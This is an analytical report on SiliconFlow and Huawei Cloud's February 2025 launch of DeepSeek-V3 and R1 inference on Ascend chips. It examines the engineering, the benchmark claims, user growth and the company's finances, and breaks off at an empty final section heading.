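# Yuan Jinhui and SiliconFlow's February 2025 launch of DeepSeek models on Huawei Ascend chips

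## What did SiliconFlow and Huawei Cloud launch, and how did it come about?

On Saturday 1 February 2025, during the Lunar New Year holiday, the Beijing start-up SiliconFlow and Huawei's cloud-computing unit, Huawei Cloud, began selling access to two large language models running on Huawei's own AI chips. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek had developed the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and published them for anyone to download. Customers sent text to the models over the internet and paid by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Jiang reported in *Tech war*, for the South China Morning Post, that SiliconFlow hosted the models and Huawei's Ascend cloud service supplied the computing power.

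The launch was news because the models ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the best AI hardware out of China, and a leading Chinese model was now being sold as a service that used none of it. The day after the launch, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein called it a "watershed moment" in a note quoted in Asia Financial's *China's Cloud Providers, Chipmakers, Rush to Use DeepSeek AI*.

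### Models, chips and export controls

The launch concerned only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and not training, which makes the model from data. DeepSeek had trained V3 on American chips, 2,048 Nvidia H800s according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who work at the company. The launch therefore could not show whether Chinese chips can train a model of this kind.

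DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both have 671 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Modelers' *DeepSeek在昇腾上的模型部署* (2025), a guide to running the models on Huawei hardware, notes that the two share the same structure and deployment method, so a company that can host V3 can host R1. SiliconFlow and Huawei launched the full versions rather than the much smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1, which need far less hardware.

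Since 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that met the limits, but the US barred sales of that too in late 2023. By early 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the H20 was the only chip of that generation that Chinese model companies could still buy. H800s already in China stayed in use, and their owners rented them out. The alternative was domestic chips, meaning AI chips designed by Chinese companies, wherever their parts are made, such as Huawei's Ascend family.

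### Yuan Jinhui and SiliconFlow

SiliconFlow's founder, Yuan Jinhui, worked mostly on training software for a decade before turning to inference. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2008 and joined Microsoft in 2013. At Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, he led the development of LightLDA, a system for training topic models, which sort large collections of documents by theme. In 2017 he left to found OneFlow, which made a deep-learning framework, software for building and training neural networks.

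iFeng's *AI Token工厂第一股要来了* (2026) reports that Light Year, the entrepreneur Wang Huiwen's new AI company, bought OneFlow in a share swap in April 2023. Wang stepped back in June for health reasons, the delivery company Meituan took over Light Year, and Yuan decided to start again. He registered SiliconFlow on 29 August 2023 and brought OneFlow's core team with him. Bamboo Works' *SiliconFlow does AI integration* describes this change as a move from training models to running them.

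The new company rents computing power, runs other companies' open models on it with its own inference engine (software that schedules requests and makes a model run efficiently on given chips), and sells the output by the token. The industry calls this model as a service. The company does not train large models or buy chips.

### From Liang's suggestion to the launch

SiliconFlow opened its token service in May 2024, the same month DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor to V3. It was an early host of V2 and ran the model on Nvidia H100s, according to a summary attached to Caixin Global's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025). The H100 detail is uncertain because the summary is AI-generated and wrong on at least one other point.

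Before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggested to Yuan that SiliconFlow host it on at least 20 H800 machines, and ideally 80. The numbers are large because DeepSeek had designed the model to run with its experts spread over many chips. Yuan estimated that this would cost 5 to 6 million yuan a month and declined.

"80 H800s" could mean 80 chips or 80 servers of eight chips each, but only the servers fit the rent. An H800 server cost about 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month, so 80 servers would cost 5.6 to 6.4 million yuan, close to Yuan's figure. Eighty chips would fill ten servers and cost at most 0.8 million yuan. Liang was therefore talking about something like 640 chips, with 160 as the minimum.

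Yuan's refusal is understandable. Six weeks of the rent would have used up SiliconFlow's entire 2024 revenue of 7.3 million yuan, and nobody outside DeepSeek had yet used the model. Cheng's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute* takes the revenue figure from the draft prospectus that SiliconFlow filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 30 June 2026.

DeepSeek then released R1, and within days its app had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. SiliconFlow did not have enough computing power to meet the demand for DeepSeek's models. On 28 January, Lunar New Year's Eve, Yuan wrote in a post that turning Liang down had been a mistake.

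The company was short of Nvidia machines, so it turned to Huawei, and the two teams worked through the holiday. The service opened four days after Yuan's post, though the joint work may well have begun before the post. Caixin Global's summary gives cost as the reason for the move to Ascend, while Yuan mainly cites a shortage of computing power. I see no real conflict between these explanations, since H800 servers were available to rent, but at a price Yuan had judged too high a few weeks earlier.

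The summary wrongly dates SiliconFlow's V3 service on Ascend to December 2024, while the company gives the date as February 2025.

### Prices, chip and performance

SiliconFlow charged 1 yuan (about US$0.13) per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million output tokens (the text the model writes) for V3. For R1, it charged 4 yuan for input and 16 yuan for output. R1's written reasoning also counts as output, so the cost gap between the two models was wider in practice than the gap in listed prices.

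The Ascend service matched DeepSeek's own prices at the time, which were 1 and 2 yuan for V3 and 4 and 16 yuan for R1, leaving aside DeepSeek's lower rate for repeated input. DeepSeek's V3 price was a promotional rate due to end on 8 February, and Jiang also describes the V3 price as discounted. These prices don't show that Ascend chips were cheap to run, since a company can sell below cost.

Some coverage made the service look cheaper than it was. AleksandarK, in *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference*, gave the prices as 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, and compared them with the US$7 per million tokens that American clouds charged for R1. The correct output price was 16 yuan, or a little over US$2, which is four times the article's figure but still well below US$7.

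The same article names the chip as the Ascend 910B and credits the South China Morning Post, but Jiang's report in that newspaper states that Huawei and SiliconFlow did not specify the chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia out?* gives only "Ascend 910x". The 910B is a reasonable guess because the Modelers guide recommends several Atlas 800I A2 servers for V3 and R1, and Huawei builds those servers around the 910B. However, the guide's recommendation is for developers and does not establish which chips Huawei used in its own data centres.

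Huawei Cloud said the service's performance matched that of "DeepSeek models run on global premium graphic processing units [GPUs]". In the passage Jiang quotes, the company did not name the GPU or make clear whether it meant speed, cost or the quality of the answers. Press reports of the launch repeated the claim without a measurement. Twenty months later, a Xinhua Finance item in Eastmoney's *硅基流动香港上市申请获证监会备案* (2026) repeated it in a slightly different form, crediting the service with matching top international GPUs on user experience and value for money, again without a figure.

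SiliconFlow reports in its listing application that R1 produced more than 1,920 tokens a second per chip on CloudMatrix, a large Huawei cluster for which the two companies developed an inference system together. That system came later, so the figure doesn't show what performance customers got in February 2025.

### Was it the first?

In the listing application, SiliconFlow claims to have been the first in the industry to offer V3 and R1 token services on domestic chips. This claim is about selling use of the models by the token, which is narrower than being the first to run them. According to the Modelers guide, V3 supported Ascend from the day of its release through Huawei's own inference engine, MindIE. Anyone with enough Ascend servers could in principle have run the model five weeks before SiliconFlow sold it, although the guide adds that many developers struggled to deploy it.

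Other companies followed almost at once. On Monday 3 February the chip designers Moore Threads and Hygon announced that their hardware would support both models. In Asia Financial's account, these announcements covered only compatibility, with no public service on sale. Li's *Top Chinese cloud platforms rally behind DeepSeek* lists the big clouds: Tencent on 2 February, Alibaba on 3 February, and Baidu soon after the holiday, with free use until 18 February. Li does not report which chips they used. ZStack, a cloud-software company, offered to install the models on customers' own machines, with Hygon and Ascend chips among the options.

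Nothing in that list contradicts the narrow form of SiliconFlow's claim, but the claim comes from the company itself, and Cheng qualifies it with "reportedly". If it is true, SiliconFlow was two days ahead of the first rival announcements on domestic chips.

SiliconFlow valued itself at 985 million yuan after a funding round agreed in January 2025 and at 2 billion yuan before the next round, in May and June. In its listing application, the company attributes the increase primarily to this "first".

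### Huawei's stake in SiliconFlow

Huawei was a shareholder in SiliconFlow as well as a partner. It invests through Hubble, a wholly owned subsidiary it set up in 2019 in response to US sanctions (Gao and Li, *Huawei's Hubble shifts gears*). Hubble first bought into SiliconFlow in a round with two agreement dates, 24 May 2024 and 16 January 2025. If Hubble bought in on the later date, it did so about two weeks before the launch.

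The share counts in the listing application point to the earlier date. By 3 September 2024, SiliconFlow had registered all but 268,680 of the round's shares, adjusted for a later capital increase. Meituan, which also invested in the round, holds exactly that number. Hubble must therefore have signed in May 2024, more than eight months before the launch, and Meituan in January 2025.

Hubble bought more shares in the May and June 2025 round at 119 yuan each, up from 40 the first time. At the filing in June 2026 it held 4.07% of the company. That is too little to control SiliconFlow, where Yuan commands about 44% of the votes, but it gave Huawei a financial interest in the start-up's success in addition to its interest in selling Ascend computing. Caixin's *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元* (2026) reported in September that SiliconFlow had raised almost 900 million yuan more, so Hubble's percentage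 has probably fallen since the filing.

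## What did it take to run DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips?

The full versions of V3 and R1 are too large for a single H800 server, so companies that host them must split them across many chips that constantly exchange data. To use Ascend chips, engineers also had to convert the models to another number format and rewrite much of the underlying software. SiliconFlow had a service running on 1 February 2025, but by Yuan's account it didn't get large-scale expert parallelism working until April.

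### Fitting the model into memory

All of a model's parameters have to be in chip memory while it runs. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number, so each model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB. In a two-byte format such as BF16, they take up about 1,342 GB.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, lists the H800's memory as 80 GB. A server of eight H800s therefore has 640 GB, 31 GB short of the 671 GB needed. The Ascend 910B normally comes with 64 GB. The later 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package, has 128 GB.

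| Chip | Memory | One-byte formats | Chips needed at one byte | Chips needed at two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 80 GB | FP8, INT8 | 9 | 17 |
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | INT8 | 11 | 21 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | INT8 | 6 | 11 |

These are minimums for the parameters alone. With eight chips to a server, the one-byte model needs two 910B servers and the two-byte model needs three.

The 910C has no native FP8 arithmetic, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers, and neither does the 910B. A host can expand the model to BF16, which takes twice the memory, or convert it to INT8, which stores each value as a whole number with a shared scaling factor. INT8 keeps the model at 671 GB, but its steps are evenly spaced, so one extreme value widens the steps and makes small values less precise. Huawei's engineers found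 that the intermediate values in the model's attention layers ranged 10 to 100 times more widely than the parameters, and they rescaled both before converting them.

Each conversation also needs memory, because the model keeps a cache of the text so far. This cache takes about 70 KB per token, according to *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (2025) by Tan, who directs a software laboratory at Huawei. DeepSeek's own service averaged 4,989 tokens of cached text, according to a DeepSeek disclosure reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. At 70 KB per token, that is about 0.35 GB per conversation.

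Sixteen 910Bs have 1,024 GB of memory in total. Storing the model at one byte per parameter leaves 353 GB, or 22 GB per chip. The simplest way to split the model is tensor parallelism, in which every chip computes a slice of every step. Zuo and colleagues point out that with DeepSeek's design, each chip in such a group keeps a complete copy of the cache. This limits the whole group's cache to the 22 GB on each chip, so two servers can hold only about 60 average conversations at once.

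### How a mixture of experts works across chips

V3 and R1 have 61 layers. In 58 of them, the model has 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Each of these layers handles a token in five steps:

1. The chip in charge of the conversation holds the token as a list of 7,168 numbers and relates it to the earlier text, a step called attention.
2. A small network called the router scores the 256 experts and picks eight.
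3. The chip sends a copy of the list to each chip that holds one of the eight. Engineers call this step dispatch.
4. The experts process their copies.
5. The results travel back, and the first chip adds them up, weighted by the router's scores, along with the shared expert's result. This step is called combine.

The next layer selects its own eight experts. Processing each token uses only 37 billion parameters, which keeps the amount of computation low. Using fewer parameters per token doesn't reduce the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

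This design makes small deployments wasteful. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory to use them, and this takes as long for one token as for a hundred. If a deployment serves 64 conversations at once, each expert receives an average of two tokens per step (64 × 8 ÷ 256), but about 87% of the experts are used if the router chooses evenly. The chips therefore read most of the model from memory but do very little computation with it. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a similar model on 16 Nvidia H20s with a batch of 64, and finds that memory traffic limits how fast the model generates text, while some arithmetic capacity goes unused.

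Expert parallelism addresses this by processing far more conversations together. Each chip keeps only a few experts, which frees memory for caches. It receives the tokens for those experts from every other chip in the group, so it can read each expert's parameters once and use them for hundreds of tokens. According to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), adding servers to such a group raises the output of each server as well as the total.

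DeepSeek built its own service this way. It separates prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, from decode, in which it writes the answer token by token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 32 H800s as the minimum unit for prefill, and Zuo and colleagues describe a decode unit of 144. One of each takes 22 servers, so Liang's suggested minimum of 20 machines was about the size of the smallest complete copy of DeepSeek's system.

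On Ascend hardware, Tan measured throughput per chip of 29 tokens a second in a cluster of 64, 640 in a cluster of 128 and 1,745 in a cluster of 288. Tan also raised the batch size from 1 to 32 and then to 96, so cluster size alone did not produce the increase. The run with a batch of one is a poor baseline, because nobody would operate a busy service that way. From the cluster of 128 to the cluster of 288, throughput per chip rose 2.7-fold while the batch size tripled.

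The chips have to exchange a lot of data. In the system Zuo and colleagues built, each copy of a token takes 7.5 KB on the way to an expert and 14 KB on the way back. Each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which adds up to roughly 10 MB of traffic for a few bytes of text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on hardware, calculates that communication over one network would take at least about 0.24 milliseconds per layer, or nearly 15 milliseconds per token over 61 layers, and faster chips would not lower that minimum.

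Routers also send more work to some experts than to others. In one layer of R1, Huawei's engineers found that the busiest expert received 30 times the average load. Every other chip has to wait for the chip that holds that expert, so operators place extra copies of busy experts on other chips.

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, questions the use of groups this large. It counts 320 GPUs for one V3 decode unit, the number in DeepSeek's original plan, and warns that network congestion grows with scale. StepFun runs attention and experts on separate chips and needs 32 GPUs for its own model. Huawei later adopted the same separation for DeepSeek's models, but spread it over all 384 chips of a cluster.

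### From the February service to the April engine

Yuan credits the quick launch to work SiliconFlow did in 2024 on operators, communication and system optimisation for Chinese chips. Operators are routines that each carry out one step of a model's calculations, such as multiplying two matrices. DeepSeek had written its operators for Nvidia's software, CUDA, but Ascend chips use Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

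Translating a model's operations one by one gives poor results. Zuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek's attention step, moved directly to Ascend, broke into many small operators that each took time to start. The direct version also stored the cache in an order that the chip had to rearrange before every calculation. The researchers merged the small operators into two large ones and stored the cache from the start in the order the chip uses. SiliconFlow says Chinese chips in general also have too little memory, slow links between chips, immature communication software and weak support for low-precision formats.

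According to Yuan, the team first handled rising traffic by adding machines, which kept the service online, but the new servers ran as inefficiently as the old ones. Meanwhile, the team prepared a new inference engine and switched to it without taking the service down. Yuan says large-scale expert parallelism was working by April 2025, and that output per unit of computing power was then dozens of times higher.

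That claim comes without a February baseline, but the memory calculation allows a rough check. If the first service ran on pairs of 910B servers with tensor parallelism, and each pair handled sixty conversations at 20 tokens a second each, about the speed of DeepSeek's own service, it would have produced 75 tokens a second per chip. A 910C has roughly the computing power of two 910Bs, so the equivalent figure for a 910C is 150. The later system that Zuo and colleagues measured reached 1,943, about 13 times as much. A gain of "dozens" of times would require a slower starting point, which a service assembled over a holiday could easily have had. A large gain is credible, but its exact size rests on Yuan's word.

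The date is plausible as well. On 5 May 2025, LMSYS published *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, which described a system running on 96 Nvidia H100s. Its developers believed it was the first open-source system to come close to DeepSeek's throughput at large scale. If Yuan's date is right, SiliconFlow had large-scale expert parallelism working on Ascend at about the time open-source developers got it working on Nvidia chips.

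### The CloudMatrix384 measurements

Zuo and colleagues published their results in June 2025. They measured the later CloudMatrix system that SiliconFlow cites in its listing application, not the February service. Yuan is not an author; ten of the 46 authors worked at SiliconFlow, which implemented the conversion to INT8, and the rest worked at Huawei.

CloudMatrix384 is a cluster of 384 two-die Ascend 910 chips in 48 servers. Its main feature is a network that connects every chip to every other at nearly the speed of links inside a server. The test used 256 of the chips, 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. The decode chips contain 320 dies, and each die held one expert. The regular experts took up 256 dies, copies of the shared expert took up 32, and spare copies of heavily used experts took up the other 32.

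On 4,096-token prompts, each chip read 5,655 tokens a second in prefill. In decode, each chip wrote 1,943 tokens a second, which corresponds to 96 conversations that each receive a new token every 49.4 milliseconds. The target was to stay below 50. Zuo and colleagues compared this with published results for R1 on Nvidia chips:

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Decode, time per token | Decode, tokens/s per TFLOPS |
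|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 test | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms | 1.29 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 | about 50.2 ms | 1.17 |
| H100, SGLang test | 6,288 | 2,172 | about 55.6 ms | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms | 0.93 |

SGLang is the open-source engine that LMSYS used. TFLOPS, trillions of calculations per second, measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed.

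The Ascend system beats only DeepSeek's live service on raw decode output, and that comparison is uneven because DeepSeek's 1,850 is an average over a full day of real traffic, while Huawei's 1,943 comes from a controlled test. DeepSeek's service occupied 227 servers on average, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The Ascend chip was 11% to 16% slower in decode than Nvidia chips in two controlled tests, with a batch size of 96 against their 128.

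Huawei and SiliconFlow instead stress output per TFLOPS, on which their system leads in decode. This measure favours chips with less arithmetic power, and judging from the figures, the Ascend chip has about 1,500 TFLOPS against nearly 2,000 for the H800. It is also an odd measure for decode, since Tan calls memory bandwidth the remaining bottleneck. Buyers who pay by the chip will care more about output per chip.

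Two of the headline numbers also depend on assumptions. The abstract's prefill figure of 6,688 tokens a second is a projection that assumes perfectly even loads on the experts. For the decode figure, the model guesses one token ahead and then checks the guess, and the test assumed that 70% of guesses succeed. That assumption looks conservative, since Tan measured success rates of 81% to 91% on three benchmarks.

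The Ascend system is clearly ahead on networking. With experts spread over 256 processors, a dispatch and a combine together took 301 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 554 on H800s. However, generating tokens faster for each user reduces each chip's total output. When the engineers tightened the latency limit from 50 milliseconds per token to 15, the batch size shrank from 96 to 8 and output per chip fell to 538 tokens a second.

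To check whether INT8 had damaged the model, the team ran 16 benchmarks on the converted R1 and on DeepSeek's official service. The converted model scored lower on 11 and higher on five. Its largest shortfall was 0.73 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese. On the mathematics contest AIME 2024, it scored 78.96 and the official service scored 78.12. These small differences are good evidence that the conversion worked, at least for tasks like those in the benchmarks.

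All these Ascend figures come from the companies that built the system. The Nvidia figures have also changed since. Developers of the open-source engine vLLM later reported about 2,200 tokens a second on each H200, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) provides outside analysis of Huawei hardware, but it covers the newer 950DT chip and a newer DeepSeek model.

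### Huawei's production service

Huawei Cloud also sells DeepSeek's models through an in-house system called xDeepServe. Huawei's engineers described it in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, which they first published in August 2025 and have since revised. The paper credits only Huawei's team, so its results are weak evidence about SiliconFlow's engine.

In xDeepServe, Huawei runs prefill on both 910B and 910C chips, because reading a prompt depends mostly on arithmetic. It runs decode only on the 910Cs in CloudMatrix384, because decode needs that system's fast links to keep dispatch and combine short. Even there, dispatch and combine took about 36% of the time in a decode test.

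That test produced 2,400 tokens a second per chip at 50 milliseconds per token. The engineers used prompts and answers of exactly 2,000 tokens each and finished all the prefill before decode began, but in the paper's conclusion they present the result as the speed in production. Their example from real operation used a different set-up, with 128 chips and prompts that averaged 13,000 tokens. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each one after that, or about 29 tokens a second. The engineers don't report throughput per chip for that set-up.

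In a large group of chips, one failed chip can also stop every chip that exchanges tokens with it. At first, Huawei restarted the whole cluster whenever this happened. Its engineers later learned to restart prefill and decode separately, and to keep decode running on fewer chips.

Tan reports that when Huawei tried its engine on live traffic, throughput was about half the benchmark figure, and blames uneven demand across the model's experts. This is the only direct comparison between test and production on Ascend.

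## How large was the demand, and what did it cost to serve?

SiliconFlow had about 127,000 registered users a month before the launch and more than 3 million within three weeks after it. Most of the new users never paid, and those who did spent about 20 yuan each in 2025. SiliconFlow had to rent chips to serve all of them, and its cloud business took in less than half of what it cost to run.

### The February rush

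Estimates of the growth in SiliconFlow's website traffic range from 30-fold to about 40-fold. Liao (2025), in *AliCloud Leads Fundraiser for Chinese AI Infrastructure Builder SiliconFlow*, reports that traffic grew 30-fold in 10 days, passed a million visits and for a while exceeded Alibaba Cloud's. Hundreds of thousands of people a day used the trial page. SiliconFlow counted over 3 million users and 100 billion tokens a day by 19 February 2025, and over 6 million users in June.

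Yuan admitted that he had expected the service to cope with the demand. It couldn't, and SiliconFlow had to limit what free users could do.

The company had also encouraged sign-ups by giving a 14-yuan credit to each new user and another to whoever had referred them. At the launch price, 14 yuan bought 875,000 tokens of R1's output, so someone trying the model casually could do so for weeks without paying.

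### What the listing application adds

SiliconFlow gives registered users and daily tokens for three dates in its listing application. The figures from February and June 2025 fit between them:

| Date | Registered users | Tokens a day | Tokens a day per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 127,133 | 47.8 billion | 376,000 |
| 19 February 2025 | over 3 million | 100 billion | about 33,000 |
| June 2025 | over 6 million | – | – |
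| December 2025 | 9,197,439 | 163.1 billion | 17,700 |
| April 2026 | 10,282,431 | 578.5 billion | 56,300 |

These figures all come from the company. The application's token figures are daily averages over a month and cover every model and chip on the platform, so they don't show how much of the traffic ran on Ascend. The February figure may cover only a single busy day.

The platform was already processing 47.8 billion tokens a day before it offered V3 or R1 on Ascend. By 19 February it had about 24 times as many users, but daily tokens had only doubled. The earlier users averaged 376,000 tokens a day each, so most were probably developers whose software called the models all day. A person typing questions into a trial page uses far fewer.

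SiliconFlow processed about 12 times as many tokens a day in April 2026 as in December 2024, but the launch explains little of that growth. Nearly 80% of the increase came in the first four months of 2026, a year after the rush. SiliconFlow says that customers who each use more than a trillion tokens a month appeared in 2026 and now account for over half of its volume. The platform processed about 17 trillion tokens a month at April's rate, so it can't have had more than 17 such customers.

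SiliconFlow was also small compared with the Chinese market. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which supplied the market data for the application, estimates that China used 2,426 trillion tokens in 2025. Even if SiliconFlow had run at its December rate all year, it would have processed about 60 trillion, or 2.5% of the total.

### Users, payers and money

Paying customers grew faster than users in 2025, but revenue grew more slowly than either:

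| Pay-per-token service | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users, year end | 127,133 | 9,197,439 | 72-fold |
| Active users | 57,431 | 5,452,952 | 95-fold |
| Paying customers | 2,455 | 716,012 | 292-fold |
| Revenue, yuan | 455,000 | 14.3 million | 31-fold |
| Revenue per paying customer, yuan | 185 | 20 | down 89% |

The service opened in May 2024, so the 2024 column covers only about eight months and the true growth rates are somewhat lower. The number of paying customers did rise 292-fold, as Cheng also reports, but the average payer spent only 6 yuan more in the year than SiliconFlow gave away to each new account. The 49 customers who reserved computing capacity for themselves, a service SiliconFlow calls dedicated instances, brought in 15 million yuan, more than the 716,012 who paid by the token.

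Many of the newcomers were consumers who wanted to chat with R1 while it was in the news. They left when large companies offered the model in their own apps, such as Tencent's Yuanbao. Figures in the application support this explanation. The pay-per-token service had about 10 million registered users in the first four months of 2026, but only 1.45 million used it. Almost 1.1 million accounts were new in those months. If all the new users tried the service, only about 370,000 of the 9.2 million earlier users returned. Even if none of the new users did, at most 16% of the earlier ones returned.

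SiliconFlow gained 9.07 million registered users in 2025 but had 5.45 million active users, so at least 3.6 million of the new accounts, or 40%, were inactive that year. Referral credits tend to produce inactive accounts, although the application gives no breakdown of why people signed up.

The people who stayed were more valuable. In 2025, 13% of active users paid. In the first four months of 2026, 44% did.

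### Yuan's forty machines

Yuan argued that selling access to models can be profitable. In his example, a company that rents 40 machines for 3 to 4 million yuan a month would take in more than 10 million if customers used them fully.

With revenue of 10 million at full use, the company covers its rent when it sells 30% to 40% of its capacity, the equivalent of running full for seven to ten hours a day. Even a popular service may fall short of this, because free users take up capacity without bringing in money, and machines rented to meet a daytime peak sit idle at night. The example also leaves out staff and every other cost except rent.

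The best-documented opposing view came from You Yang, founder of Luchen Technology, a smaller Chinese AI infrastructure company. Luchen is a close comparison because it also launched R1 on Ascend chips in early February, according to unwire.hk (2025), a Hong Kong technology site. Luchen offered free trials and, like Huawei Cloud, said performance matched that of high-end GPUs. On 1 March it announced that it would close the service within a week and refund unused balances.

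Luchen gave no reason in its notice. TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025) reports that insiders told Sina Tech the cause was high running costs. You Yang said that the real cost of the service was far above the theoretical cost. DeepSeek's supporters attacked him online, and he deleted the post and apologised.

The theoretical cost was being discussed because DeepSeek had just reported that its own service could in theory earn a profit of 545% on its costs, or revenue of 6.45 times cost, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 times in Yuan's example. DeepSeek calculated its figure by pricing all its traffic at R1's rates, including the tokens it gave away. Yuan's example was more cautious but has the same weakness, because it starts from what machines could earn at full capacity.

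Yuan and You may both have been right, at different times. The previous section's rough estimate for a simple Ascend set-up in February was 75 tokens a second per chip, or 600 for a server of eight. At R1's launch prices, and with four input tokens for every output token, a server running at that speed all month would earn about 50,000 yuan. Forty such servers would earn 2 million, less than the rent in Yuan's example. Earning Yuan's 10 million would take about five times that output, which is plausible only with efficient software such as the engine SiliconFlow had working by April, a month after Luchen left the business.

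This estimate depends on an assumed setup, and Ascend servers may have cost less to rent than the machines Yuan had in mind. Still, it suggests that a host with a hastily assembled service could lose money on every customer, and that gaining more customers would not have fixed this.

### The 2025 accounts

SiliconFlow made a gross loss of 13.3 million yuan in 2025. Its revenue rose more than sevenfold to 55.3 million yuan, but its direct cost of sales rose to 68.6 million. Computing costs, almost all of them rent, made up 86.9% of the cost of sales.

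Cheng and 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, both conclude that SiliconFlow spent 1.24 yuan for every yuan of tokens it sold. That understates the problem. The 1.24 is an average over the whole company, and nearly half of its revenue came from installing software on customers' own machines, which needs no rented chips. The accounts that SiliconFlow published in its application separate the two businesses:

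| 2025, million yuan | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on customers' machines | 26.1 | 4.6 | +21.5 |
| Public cloud | 29.3 | 64.1 | −34.8 |
| Whole company | 55.3 | 68.6 | −13.3 |
| Public cloud with free use by non-payers | 29.3 | 118.3 | −89.0 |

In the cloud business, which includes the DeepSeek services, each yuan of revenue cost 2.19 yuan. The last row adds 54.2 million yuan of computing for people who used free vouchers and had never paid. SiliconFlow books this under marketing, so the gross loss excludes it. Including it raises the cost to about 4 yuan per yuan of cloud revenue.

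The vouchers cost SiliconFlow about 76 yuan for each paying customer it had in 2025, while the average customer spent 20 yuan. The company plans to hand out fewer vouchers, though it says they were more than advertising because the free traffic helped its engineers find faults and improve the service.

In Yuan's example, machines at full use earn 2.5 to 3.3 yuan for each yuan of rent, so they break even when 30% to 40% of capacity is sold. SiliconFlow's cloud business earned 0.49 yuan for each yuan of computing in its cost of sales. At the prices he assumed, that corresponds to selling 15% to 20% of capacity, or 8% to 10% if the free vouchers are included. Lower prices, as well as idle machines, could account for part of the gap, and Cheng blames a price war among token sellers.

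SiliconFlow itself mainly blames low utilisation. It says it rented enough computing capacity to keep the service available while usage was still growing, and did so on short terms, which cost more than annual contracts. It now wants to sign longer leases, pay some suppliers a share of revenue instead of fixed rent, and sell idle night-time capacity to laboratories and companies for work that can wait.

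The cloud business's gross loss shrank from 272% of its revenue in 2024 to 119% in 2025, which SiliconFlow credits to larger scale, better software and higher machine utilization. Counting the vouchers removes most of that improvement, because the cost per yuan of revenue then fell only from 4.6 to 4.0 yuan. The accounts end in December 2025, before the jump in token use. They also don't separate DeepSeek's models from others or Ascend from Nvidia, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the service launched in February 2025 made or lost money.

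The gross loss was also a small part of the company's total loss of 345.5 million yuan. The company spent 209.2 million on research and development, including 45.2 million on additional rented computing power. About 158 million of the total loss came from share awards to staff and interest recorded on investors' rights to sell their shares back. Without those two items, the loss would have been 187.1 million yuan.

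### Investors paid for the growth

The launch brought in far more money from investors than from customers. SiliconFlow's valuation rose from 985 million yuan after its pre-A round to 2 billion yuan before its series A, an increase the company credits mainly to the launch. That increase was 18 times its 2025 revenue.

The company's explanation is credible but hard to separate from other possible explanations. SiliconFlow also gained millions of users between the two funding rounds, and DeepSeek's success had made investors more interested in any company that could run its models. A host with enough Nvidia chips might have gained much of the same traffic. SiliconFlow also benefits from an account that credits its engineering.

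Investors put 286 million yuan into the series A, more than three times the cloud business's 2025 loss including vouchers. Alibaba Cloud, a much larger seller of the same kind of service, led the round, according to Liao. The money let SiliconFlow keep running a service at a loss, whether or not Yuan was right that it could be profitable.

The 经济参考报 report warns that SiliconFlow was running short of cash. It divides the 272 million yuan the company held at the end of 2025 by monthly spending of 14.8 million and gets about 18 months. But by the time the report appeared in July 2026, SiliconFlow had raised another 1.48 billion yuan in three rounds, according to its application, enough for more than eight years at the 2025 spending rate. Caixin Global's *SiliconFlow Raises $294 Million as China’s AI Inference Demand Surges* (2026) puts the series B alone at more than 2 billion yuan. The figures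 may differ because of how the company grouped and announced its rounds.

The last of those rounds valued SiliconFlow at 7.74 billion yuan, almost eight times its value just before the launch. The company attributes the most recent increases to its 10 million registered users and its first day of processing more than a trillion tokens. Sales abroad were also growing, and passed US$1 million in May 2026 alone, more than three times the total for all of 2025.

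## What did Yuan say it showed about Chinese chips, and does the evidence bear him out?

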